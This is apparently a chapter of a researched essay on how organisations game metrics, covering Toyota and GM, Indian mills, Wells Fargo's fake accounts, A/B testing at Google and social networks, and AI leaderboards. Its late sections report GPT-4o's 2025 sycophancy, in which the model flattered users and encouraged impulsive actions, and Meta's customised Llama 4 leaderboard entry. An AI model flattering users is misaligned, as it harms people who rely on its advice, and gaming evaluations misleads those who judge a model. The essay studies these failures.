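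But Toyota did attach consequences to some of its figures. It gave less business to suppliers who missed its targets for cost and defects, and eventually dropped those who didn't improve. At NUMMI, Bob Silva, a team leader and critic of the system, complained that managers had begun calculating who was causing stoppages. He said group leaders would rush to restart the line without asking why a worker had pulled the cord. Adler's later interviews suggested that this was temporary. The plant also judged its progress on quality partly by the fall in the number of cord pulls, which can fall because workers report fewer of the problems they see, just as a count of reported crimes can fall because people report fewer of them.

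Measuring people's work may distort it even if managers offer no bonus. Ben Horowitz, who once ran a large engineering group at the software company Netscape, describes an example in *When Employees Misinterpret Managers* (Horowitz, 2011). He tracked one product's schedule, features and quality, and discussed them at every staff meeting. The team delivered every feature on time with very few bugs, but the product was mediocre. Horowitz concluded that "metrics are incentives". This is one manager's recollection, but it fits Silva's complaint. Staff notice what their boss asks about and may assume that their careers depend on it.

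### Counting defects in Indian mills

Between 2008 and 2010, economists tested whether better management would help Indian cotton mills, many of which kept few systematic records (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011, *Does Management Matter?*). Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each of 28 plants belonging to 17 firms. At a randomly chosen group of these plants, they stayed another four months to help introduce 38 practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and recording defects and the reasons for breakdowns.

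In the published study, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the practices raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year, compared with an estimate of 11 per cent in the 2011 working paper. A summary by the Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third and that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. Plants that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily meetings about quality. Within three years, the firms that received the full help had opened more plants.

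Recording defects can improve quality, but rewarding workers for a low count can reduce it. A mill that records defects by shift, loom and design might find that two looms produce most of its flawed cloth, and repair them. The weavers lose nothing if the records are accurate. If the owner paid each weaver a bonus for a low defect count, the weavers would have a reason to overlook flaws, and the records would become less useful for finding the bad looms.

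The trial supports the first half of this argument better than the second. It didn't compare plants that only counted defects with plants that also paid for low counts. It also introduced the 38 practices together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from measurement. The firms were volunteers, and only 17 of the 66 that the consultants contacted took part.

It also reports that better figures led owners to give their plant managers more freedom over hiring, investment and pay, because the owners could now see how the plants were doing. At USAID, by contrast, figures mostly reduced the freedom of people in the field. A mill owner, unlike a member of Congress, keeps the profit when a manager's judgement turns out well, so he has a reason to let a good manager depart from the plan.

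### How long the market took

The mills had survived for about 20 years on average without these practices. Many owners thought their quality was good enough because it matched that of other local firms, and competition had not driven badly run mills out of business. GM was also protected from strong competition. Helper and Henderson describe the American car industry of the 1950s and 1960s as a fairly collusive oligopoly, in which a few large companies avoided competing hard. When the Fremont plant opened in the early 1960s, imports had only 5 per cent of the American market, according to AME, an association of manufacturers. GM's treatment of its suppliers was probably profitable at the time, since suppliers it could easily replace could not bargain for a share of its high profits.

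GM lost market share slowly, even after strong rivals arrived. If its share had fallen at a steady rate from 1980 to 2009, it would have lost just under 3 per cent of its remaining share each year. At that rate, a chief executive who served for five years from 1980 would have seen the share fall from 46 to 40 per cent, and could easily have blamed a recession or the yen. Roger Smith, who took over in 1981, won a magazine's chief executive of the year award while neglecting small cars and doing little to spread what GM had learned at NUMMI.

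The market was slow partly because buyers can't judge a new car's reliability in the showroom. They rely on the brand's reputation, which reflects cars it made years ago. This protected GM while its quality was poor, but also meant GM gained little at first from improving. The cars NUMMI built for Chevrolet, one of GM's brands, were as good as Toyotas, yet they sold badly and at lower prices. Chevrolet's quality rankings did not begin to approach Toyota's until 2012, three years after GM went bankrupt and survived only because the government rescued it.

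GM might have escaped the penalty if it had faced fewer rivals. From 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, rising to 1.85 million in 1984, according to Autoblog's *This is How Toyota Taught GM How To Build Cars*. The limit raised the price of Japanese cars, but it also encouraged Japanese companies to build factories in America. If the American government had kept out those factories too, most buyers would have been choosing between GM, Ford and Chrysler. Missing parts and rattling doors would still have annoyed them, but they would have had little reason to think anyone could do better, and GM could probably have kept its lines moving for decades longer.

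## Wells Fargo: sales counts and a late penalty

Between 2002 and 2016, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts and other products without customers' authorisation, mainly to meet sales goals. A customer may never learn that a bank employee has opened an account in their name.

### Products per household

Wells Fargo judged its branches largely by cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, such as a credit card to someone with a current account. The bank's headline figure was the cross-sell ratio, the average number of products per customer household. The emphasis on it came from Norwest, which merged with Wells Fargo in 1998. Wells Fargo published the ratio in its reports to investors from at least 2000 until 2016. At the end of 2013 it was 6.16.

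The ratio was at first a sensible proxy for customer loyalty. A family that keeps its wages, savings and mortgage at one bank presumably trusts that bank and would find it tedious to leave. The bank can count the family's products every quarter, but it learns how loyal the family is only when a competitor makes a better offer. However, customers probably bought more products because they were loyal, and pressing a second savings account on them would not make them more loyal.

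Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the regional branches from 2002 and the whole branch division from 2007, warned in a 2004 email that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone would produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, quotes the email and says she did not follow her own advice.

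### Nine sales a day

Senior managers usually raised the sales plans every year, expected only half the regions to meet them, and passed the goals down to the branches. Daily reports ranked managers by sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made about eleven could earn $500. Two more sales a day come to about 125 a quarter, so the banker received roughly $2 for each extra sale.

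Few people would risk their careers for a bonus of $2 an account, and employees whom the bank caught seldom mentioned it. They talked about pressure from managers, some of whom demanded sales figures several times a day. Many staff feared for their jobs. This explanation may be partly self-serving, but the goals were out of reach. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true in 2020, people in various parts of the division thought by about 2010 that they could not meet the sales plans by selling products customers wanted.

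Past gaming also made later goals harder to meet. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products in a year, 200 of them worthless, and its goal rises from that total by 5 per cent a year. If customers want no more than 800 useful products, staff must sell 250 worthless ones a year later and 476 five years later.

The bank checked the quality of sales, but employees gamed the checks too. To get credit for a new account, they often needed the customer to put money in it, so some moved money from the customer's other accounts without asking. The bank also surveyed customers by telephone. In one branch, the manager and her staff falsified customers' phone numbers to avoid the survey, and the bank had to delete at least 192 of the numbers. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep the share of funded accounts above the required 87.5 per cent, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of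 reaching 100 per cent.

These habits spread further because the top-selling bankers often became managers and took their methods with them when they changed branches. Arizona rose from last to first in the regional sales rankings within two years, through intense pressure and some good management. Other regional leaders went to study the techniques of Arizona's head, whom Tolstedt held up as a model.

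### Fourteen years of warnings

In 2002 Wells Fargo discovered that almost all the staff at a Colorado branch had been gaming a sales promotion, partly by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. It dismissed several people and introduced ethics training. By 2004 its internal investigators expected 680 cases of gaming that year, up from 63 in 2000. One investigator wrote that staff felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals. He noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their incentives. Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that his recommendations reached the top of the bank.

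Allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The workforce also grew, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. Regional managers complained about the goals, but in 2012 a senior colleague said the head of the division would not give way because she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". Investors were used to seeing the cross-sell ratio rise.

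In October and December 2013 the Los Angeles Times published articles about the sales culture in Wells Fargo's Los Angeles branches. John Stumpf, the chief executive, asked how many people the bank was dismissing for sales misconduct and was told about 1 per cent of the division's staff a year. He took this as proof that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly, but the figure included only those who had been caught, and different people were caught each year.

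The Los Angeles city attorney sued Wells Fargo in May 2015. The bank settled with the city and two federal regulators in September 2016 and ended its sales goals the following month. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorised accounts at up to 2.1 million. *The “King of Cross-Sell” and the Race to Eight*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, notes that the regulators' order went back only to 2011, although the ratio had risen faster before then.

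| Date | Penalty |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | The bank agrees to pay $185 million. Stumpf gives up share awards worth about $41 million, and Tolstedt loses about $19 million |
| April 2017 | The board takes back $28 million of Stumpf's pay and cancels Tolstedt's share options, worth about $47 million |
| February 2018 | The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stops the bank from growing |
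| 2020 | The bank agrees to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations |
| June 2025 | The Federal Reserve lifts the limit on growth |

### Who could have noticed

Many customers had little chance of noticing. The bank generally closed accounts without money in them after 60 to 90 days, and only 1.7 per cent of them had fees that it didn't reverse. Millions of customer records contained an employee's email address, a false phone number or a branch's address, so messages about an account might never reach the customer. Some customers did complain, but the bank usually treated each complaint as a separate case.

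Investors saw the ratio every quarter, but not how many of the products customers used. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the bank had at one point described them as products "used" by customers, although its executives knew that many were unused. Rival banks could see the ratio too, but an idle account at Wells Fargo took no business from them, and they presumably had little to gain by accusing a competitor without evidence.

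The bank's internal auditors had the evidence but misread it. They rated the system for detecting misconduct "Effective" because it kept finding offenders, whom the bank then dismissed. They also judged the bonus schemes largely from the written plans, without asking bankers how the schemes affected them.

Since at least 2002, the board's audit committee had received reports that mentioned gaming among dozens of other matters. Managers did not tell the board that sales practices were a serious risk until 2014. Directors had asked for the total number of dismissals, but in May 2015 managers told them that one investigation had led to 230. More than 1,200 people had left over sales misconduct in each of the two previous years. The directors learned from the 2016 settlement that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people in five years.

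This is the directors' own account, and it favours them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that it mostly ignored the board's central role. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called such reports independent in name only. The Federal Reserve apparently wanted changes on the board. When it restricted the bank's growth, it announced that the bank would replace four directors within the year, according to a press release cited by House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

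### What the false accounts were worth

The false accounts earned the bank little directly. It admitted collecting millions of dollars in fees and interest to which it had no right, a small sum for a bank of its size. Wells Fargo's directors say low-quality accounts cost the bank money. Managers tolerated these accounts because they feared stricter rules would also reduce useful sales. The division's head of planning reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

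If he was right, the bank profited mainly from the pressure that produced the false accounts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, likewise alleged in its charges against former executives that the sales model was highly profitable because unreasonable goals produced more *legitimate* sales than reasonable ones would have.

The effect of the false accounts on the share price is harder to estimate. When consultants to the directors excluded all the unfunded and suspected false accounts opened between 2011 and 2015 from the ratio, it fell by at most 0.04, or less than 1 per cent. If the share price had moved in proportion to the ratio, these accounts would have added about $1.6 billion to the value of a bank worth $250 billion. The true effect could be smaller, because investors also looked at profits. It could also be larger, because investors cared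 about growth, and without these accounts the ratio would have been flat in the last quarter of 2012 instead of rising.

The SEC nevertheless found that unused and unauthorised products had substantially inflated the ratio. Both findings may be right, because the SEC's category also includes products that customers had agreed to but did not use.

### How long gaming paid

A branch manager who gamed her figures risked dismissal. Suppose one manager in ten did so, and the bank dismissed 1 per cent of all managers a year for it, the same rate as for staff in general. A manager who gamed her figures then had a 10 per cent chance of dismissal each year, and an even chance of being dismissed within six to seven years. About 11 per cent of branch managers left each year anyway, so she was roughly as likely to leave for another reason first. But if only 3 per cent of managers gamed their figures,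 the same dismissal rate would give each of them an even chance of being dismissed within two years. An honest manager who missed her goals could also lose her job, though nobody has established how often this happened.

Executives went longer without a penalty. Tolstedt ran the branches for 14 years after the Colorado case, then lost about $66 million in shares and options. If she would otherwise have kept all of it, she came out ahead financially only if the sales model had raised her earnings by more than $4.7 million a year. An executive who retired in 2012 would probably have kept everything. These calculations leave out legal consequences, which for Tolstedt included a 2023 agreement to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination (Justice Department, *United States v. Tolstedt*, 2023).

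If the pressure added $1 billion a year to profits from 2002 to 2016, the company gained $14 billion. The two settlements cost it $3.2 billion. The limit on growth probably cost much more. It kept the bank's assets below $1.95 trillion, according to FindLaw's *Wells Fargo Admits to Fraudulent Accounts and Overcharges for Foreign Exchange Services*. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent a year and earned 1 per cent on the extra assets, it lost about $17 billion over seven years. On these assumptions, the company was ahead until 2023, 21 years after the Colorado case.

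| Extra profit each year, 2002–2016 | When total losses overtook total gains |
|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 2021 |
| $1 billion | 2023 |
| $2 billion | Not by 2025 |

The estimate omits customers who left after the scandal, which makes gaming look too profitable. It also omits interest on the early gains and attributes the whole limit to sales practices, although the Federal Reserve cited other compliance failures. Those two choices have the opposite effect. Shareholders who sold before September 2016 avoided all of these losses.

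### A market penalty or a regulator's

Ngo could count Wells Fargo as an organisation that neglected its purpose and suffered for it. The ratio stopped growing in 2014 as managers lowered the goals and tightened their checks, before any regulator had fined the bank. FindLaw also reports that the bank decided in 2017 to close more than 400 of its roughly 6,000 branches because the scandal had reduced its profits.

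But competition did little to punish the gaming until outsiders exposed it. General Motors lost customers slowly because reputations lag behind quality, whereas many Wells Fargo customers didn't know about the misconduct. Reporters and a city lawyer made it public, and regulators then imposed the large penalties. Even the regulators depended partly on what the bank told them, and when the OCC examined it in 2015, managers understated both the sales pressure and the misconduct. The case is therefore better evidence that governments can punish gaming than that competition will, though the threat of punishment had not prevented 14 years of it.

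The limit on growth countered selection better than the fines did. A fine takes back some of what a bank has gained but lets it keep growing in the same way. Under the 2018 order, Wells Fargo could not grow until it had improved its governance and risk management and completed an outside review. The Federal Reserve (2025) eventually judged that it had met these conditions. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the bank's shares surged on the news that the limit had been lifted, so investors evidently thought it had still been costing the bank a lot.

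## Consumer software: clicks and approval against lasting use

Software companies notice some effects of a product change within days and others only after months, if at all, even though they record nearly everything their users do. Unlike the Wells Fargo customers who never knew about their extra accounts, people who use a search engine or a social network see the product every day, and most of them can stop using it if it annoys them.

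### Trials on live users

In an A/B test, a software company shows a new version of its product to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares what the two groups do. Because the groups are random, any clear difference between them is probably due to the new version. A company with millions of users can detect tiny differences in clicks, time spent or revenue within days, which makes A/B testing close to an ideal form of the trial and error that Christiano expected to favour measured goals.

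*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a social network wants to keep its users entertained so that they see more advertising, but this aim is too broad for choosing which post to show a user next. The network therefore ranks posts by something it can predict for each one, such as the chance of a click or a reply.

Users may take months to change their habits, and most trials end long before that. Managers may not wait that long either. *Optimizing for the wrong thing* (2023), a blog post, describes a hypothetical executive who fills the product with ads to earn a bonus tied to next quarter's revenue, and has moved to another job by the time customers gradually leave.

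A made-up example shows how far a short trial can mislead. Suppose that extra ads raise revenue by 10 per cent at once, but users gradually learn to ignore ads until they are 15 per cent less likely to click on one. If half of this learning happens in the first 60 days, half of the remainder in the next 60, and so on, then after t days:

revenue compared with before = 1.10 × (1 − 0.15 × (1 − 2^(−t/60)))

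| Time since the change | Daily revenue compared with before |
|---|---|
| First day | 10% higher |
| Two weeks | 7.5% higher |
| 81 days | The same |
| One year | 6.3% lower |

A two-week trial would strongly favour the extra ads. Total revenue for the first three months would still be almost 4 per cent higher, so the executive would get his bonus. It would take about six and a half months for the company to lose more than it had gained.

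### How Google measured what users learn

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on search advertising at Google, wanted to measure this kind of learning. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), they call it "ads blindness" when users learn to ignore ads and "ads sightedness" when they learn to pay more attention to them.

Running an ordinary trial for longer doesn't solve the problem. After three months, the group that sees more ads differs from the other group both because it has more ads to click on and because its users have changed their habits. The immediate effect of the extra ads is usually much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to Google's systems. These shifts can completely hide the change in habits. In a blog post about the research, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the three say that correcting for them statistically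 is basically impossible.

Google solved the problem by giving both groups the same treatment once the trial had ended. For example, one group might see five ads per search for three months while the other sees four, after which both see four. If the first group then clicks 3 per cent less often on the same ads, its users probably learned to ignore ads during the trial. Google also compared the groups before each trial to check that they started out alike.

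This method gives no result until the trial is over, so they added another group. Each day, Google's software filled it with new browsers from a large pool that normally saw four ads, and showed them five for that day only. On day 60, both groups would be seeing five ads, one for the sixtieth day in a row and the other for the first time. A difference in how often they clicked would show what users had learned so far.

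Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the ads they had seen, then gradually settled at a new level. Quality meant how relevant an ad was and how good the page it linked to was. Each study typically took about three months, so the team had few results, but enough to build a simple model that predicted the long-run effect of a change from short-run measures. The model worked for changes to which ads appeared, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict.

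Google recognises browsers by cookies, small files that many people delete, so the findings might apply only to the unusual users who keep them for months. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this unlikely, because cookie deletion would not explain why better ads reliably led to more clicking.

Google used the results to change its products. In 2011 it changed its formula for choosing ads to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, the cut substantially reduced revenue in the short run but had a neutral effect in the long run, and it improved users' experience. Their blog post calls the effect on the business positive. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a later commentary, makes the stronger claim that Google made more money by showing fewer ads. Even if the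 long-run effect on revenue was only neutral, an ordinary trial would have led Google to reject a change that left users better off.

Google presumably always wanted people to keep clicking for years, but its figures showed only the benefit of extra ads. Once it could also measure how much extra ads reduced later clicking, employees who wanted fewer ads could weigh that reduction against the revenue Google would lose by showing fewer. In this case a hard-to-measure goal won because somebody found a way to measure it.

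The goal was still commercial, though, and the study did not end the pressure for more ads. In 2015 Google decided to test a fourth ad above its search results. The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020) reports that some employees feared this would reduce the quality of the results, but that the company was under pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations. The reported reason for the test was therefore growth rather than concern for users, though the fourth ad may have done well in long-run tests too.

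Google also had few serious rivals. A US court's 2024 antitrust ruling noted an internal study which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*, a law firm's summary of the ruling. Bad ads may have been an exception because users could stop clicking on them without switching to another search engine.

### A year of fewer notifications

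Facebook's analysts found a similar delay in how people respond to notifications. In an experiment described in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. These users used Facebook less at first, and a company relying on a short trial would have gone back to sending more. But the analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the site more, so they ran the experiment for a year. Use slowly recovered, and by the end the people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

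The analysts published the result partly to persuade data teams at other companies to run longer trials. Companies are more likely to publicise experiments that turn out well, so this one doesn't show how often waiting for long-term results is worthwhile. Engineers at Instagram, which belongs to the same company, had been predicting whether a user would click on a notification. But someone who was about to open the app anyway may also click, so the engineers began predicting whether the notification would change what the user did. Meta (2022) reports that this change let Instagram send substantially fewer notifications without any decline in use.

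The restraint may not have lasted. The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024), a newsletter item based on data in the Wall Street Journal, reports that nearly every major social media app sent more notifications in January 2024 than in July 2023, with the largest increase at Instagram. Some of the increase could be seasonal or due to new features. But each new team that adds a feature has to pass its own short trial, and an extra notification about the feature will probably help.

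### What people click on and what they say they want

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful interactions with one another. Stratechery's *Facebook’s Motivations* quotes his announcement, in which he cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be.

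Software cannot count meaningful interactions, so Facebook's engineers gave more weight to comments, shares and emotional reactions. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Facebook's researchers had warned in them that the new ranking was rewarding outrage, since quarrels also produce many comments. Some European political parties had told the company that they were posting more attacks on their opponents as a result. Zuckerberg had chosen a goal that was harder to measure, but the company still pursued it through a proxy that was easy to satisfy by making people angry.

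Outsiders can rarely test such a ranking, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the one used by Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, through each person's browser, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, share, linger or engage in other ways. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

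The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
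| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in trials that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet users liked its selection only slightly more than a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political tweets less. The algorithm left people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because Twitter would want them to come back.

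*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. People who object to a post may reply to argue with it, and the algorithm then shows them more posts like it. The data are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test it experimentally.

Ranking posts by what users say they want can leave some hostility in place. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by their survey answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. They became less common in a further test that favoured the less hostile tweet when survey ratings were tied. The re-ranking was also limited to those twenty or so tweets,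 half of which the algorithm had picked.

Companies can please users and also keep them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists, with seven large platforms represented. In the published version of the Twitter study, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists agreed that asking users about individual posts, and using the answers in ranking, can make people more likely to keep using a platform. But few users answer surveys, while every user produces clicks, so engineers have far more data for predicting clicks. Most ranking still depends on them.

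### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

During this stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can press. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked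 beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The buttons were therefore probably only part of the cause.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, and an A/B test suggested that the small number of users who had tried the new version liked it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite this impression, which nobody could quantify, and later called this the wrong decision.

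The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could clearly see the problem. That night it changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many could have received bad advice in the meantime. OpenAI admitted that, as well as flattering people, the model had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

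OpenAI corrected the problem much faster than General Motors and Wells Fargo, which took years. But this is weak evidence that competition punishes a company for pursuing the wrong measure. OpenAI's accounts of the episode do not mention users leaving, and the A/B test had given the company reason to expect them to stay. The flattery was crude enough for people to recognise and complain about, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once. Its managers also seem to have been embarrassed that the model broke their own published rules for its behaviour.

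Subtler flattery would have been much harder to catch. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he should put his savings into a café, the model praises his poor plan in a sober tone, and he presses the thumbs-up button. If the café closes eighteen months later, he may blame the rent or the weather, and OpenAI will probably never hear about it. The answer would count as a success in a trial that measured approval after two weeks, and also in one that measured whether he still used ChatGPT after a year.

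OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction should reduce flattery that people come to resent but would do little about flattery they keep enjoying.

### Which harms make users leave

Users notice intrusive advertising and can go elsewhere, so competition can correct it. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering about 10 million people. People who had seen intrusive ads visited, searched and clicked up to 6 per cent less, and the effect continued over sixty days. A company that measures for long enough will see this loss and has a financial reason to prevent it.

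Ordinary ads seem to bother people much less. Facebook has for years kept a random group of users who see no ads in their feeds. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) compared how much 53,083 users with and without ads valued the service, and found no significant difference. Either the ads are a small nuisance or they have an offsetting benefit, such as helping people discover products. A rival that offered the same network without ads might therefore attract fewer people than its founders hoped.

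Other harms don't make users leave. Cal Newport's *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* describes an experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook. Those who did so gained about an hour a day and reported small improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Many of them had presumably used the site for years and would have counted as loyal customers in a trial of any length. Google's method can detect when people become less willing to click, but it can't show whether clicking less would make them better off.

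Video sites may face the same problem. Google once treated more hours spent on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier. Thomas (2019) reports in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* a former YouTube engineer's claim that this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that other media are lying watch more YouTube. Later research cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so the algorithm may be less to blame. Either way, people who watch YouTube for hours a day because they no longer trust newspapers are unlikely to stop using it.

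A/B tests are badly suited to finding harms that fall on non-users or on all users alike, because they compare one group of users with another. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that Google's trials could not measure how a change affected advertisers and publishers, or how they reacted to it. Research on political polarisation has a similar limitation. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking of posts for some users had no significant effect on their hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months. But if a ranking that promotes angry posts leads politicians to write angrier ones, users in both groups will see them, and comparing the groups will not reveal the harm.

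## AI developers: benchmark scores, cheating agents and counts of code

AI developers judge a new model largely by benchmarks, sets of tasks that software can usually mark within hours. Customers, investors and journalists use the scores to compare companies. Developers also train models on tasks that software can mark, which reinforces whatever scores well. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they can't. If he was right, AI companies should be among the first places where the gap grows.

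### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Some benchmarks use human votes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that an organisation called LMArena runs, type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with a formula that statisticians also use to rank chess players. It gives each model a strength (s) and assumes:

probability that model 1 beats model 2 = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

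A model's published score rises with the logarithm of its strength. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of their contests.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and an experimental version of one, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on Chatbot Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and released a different one to the public. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

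In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did credit the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models, but that Meta never mentioned that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

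LMArena corrected its leaderboard within days. Anyone can download Llama models, so it could add the public version, which ranked 32nd by 11 April, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena also tightened its rules. A year later Meta introduced a successor, Muse Spark, its first model under a new head of AI, Alexandr Wang, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark* (April 2026). The embarrassment may have contributed to the change, but the public model's low rank would have been a problem for Meta even if it had never submitted a different version to LMArena. Meta also earns its money from advertising, so it could withstand a disappointing model better than a company that sells only AI models.

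Voters presumably liked the chattier answers, much as some users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew later the same month. The leaderboard measured the voters' preference correctly, but for a model that was not available to them.

### Publishing the best of 27 scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had let a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, but they also ran experiments whose results don't depend on their claims about those companies.

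In one experiment, researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points in either direction. By a rough calculation, if a company submitted 27 identical models with errors of that size, the highest score would on average be about 22 points above the model's true strength, even if every vote were sincere. This advantage should shrink if the chosen model goes on collecting votes, but the company will already have announced its rank.

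The advantage is greater when the versions differ. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more versions, but their reported results are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

Large companies also received more of the questions that visitors asked. OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of all the data. To measure how training on these questions affected performance, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of the training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each copy on Arena questions left out of the training data and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the Arena questions, another AI model judged each copy's answers against those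 of an older Llama model.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Contests won on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the model's success on Arena questions but did not improve its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Some of this improvement may be useful, because people ask chatbots such questions and MMLU is a narrow test too. But Arena visitors aren't typical customers. In one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

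Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish the score of every version a company submits. A company could still test 27 versions, but readers would see all 27 scores.

### Two coding tests that wore out

Programming looks easier to judge than conversation, because software can check whether code works. In 2024 OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source programs. A model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair. After the model changes the code, software runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company's safety rules treated the ability to do such work unaided as a sign of risk, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions as well as sales.

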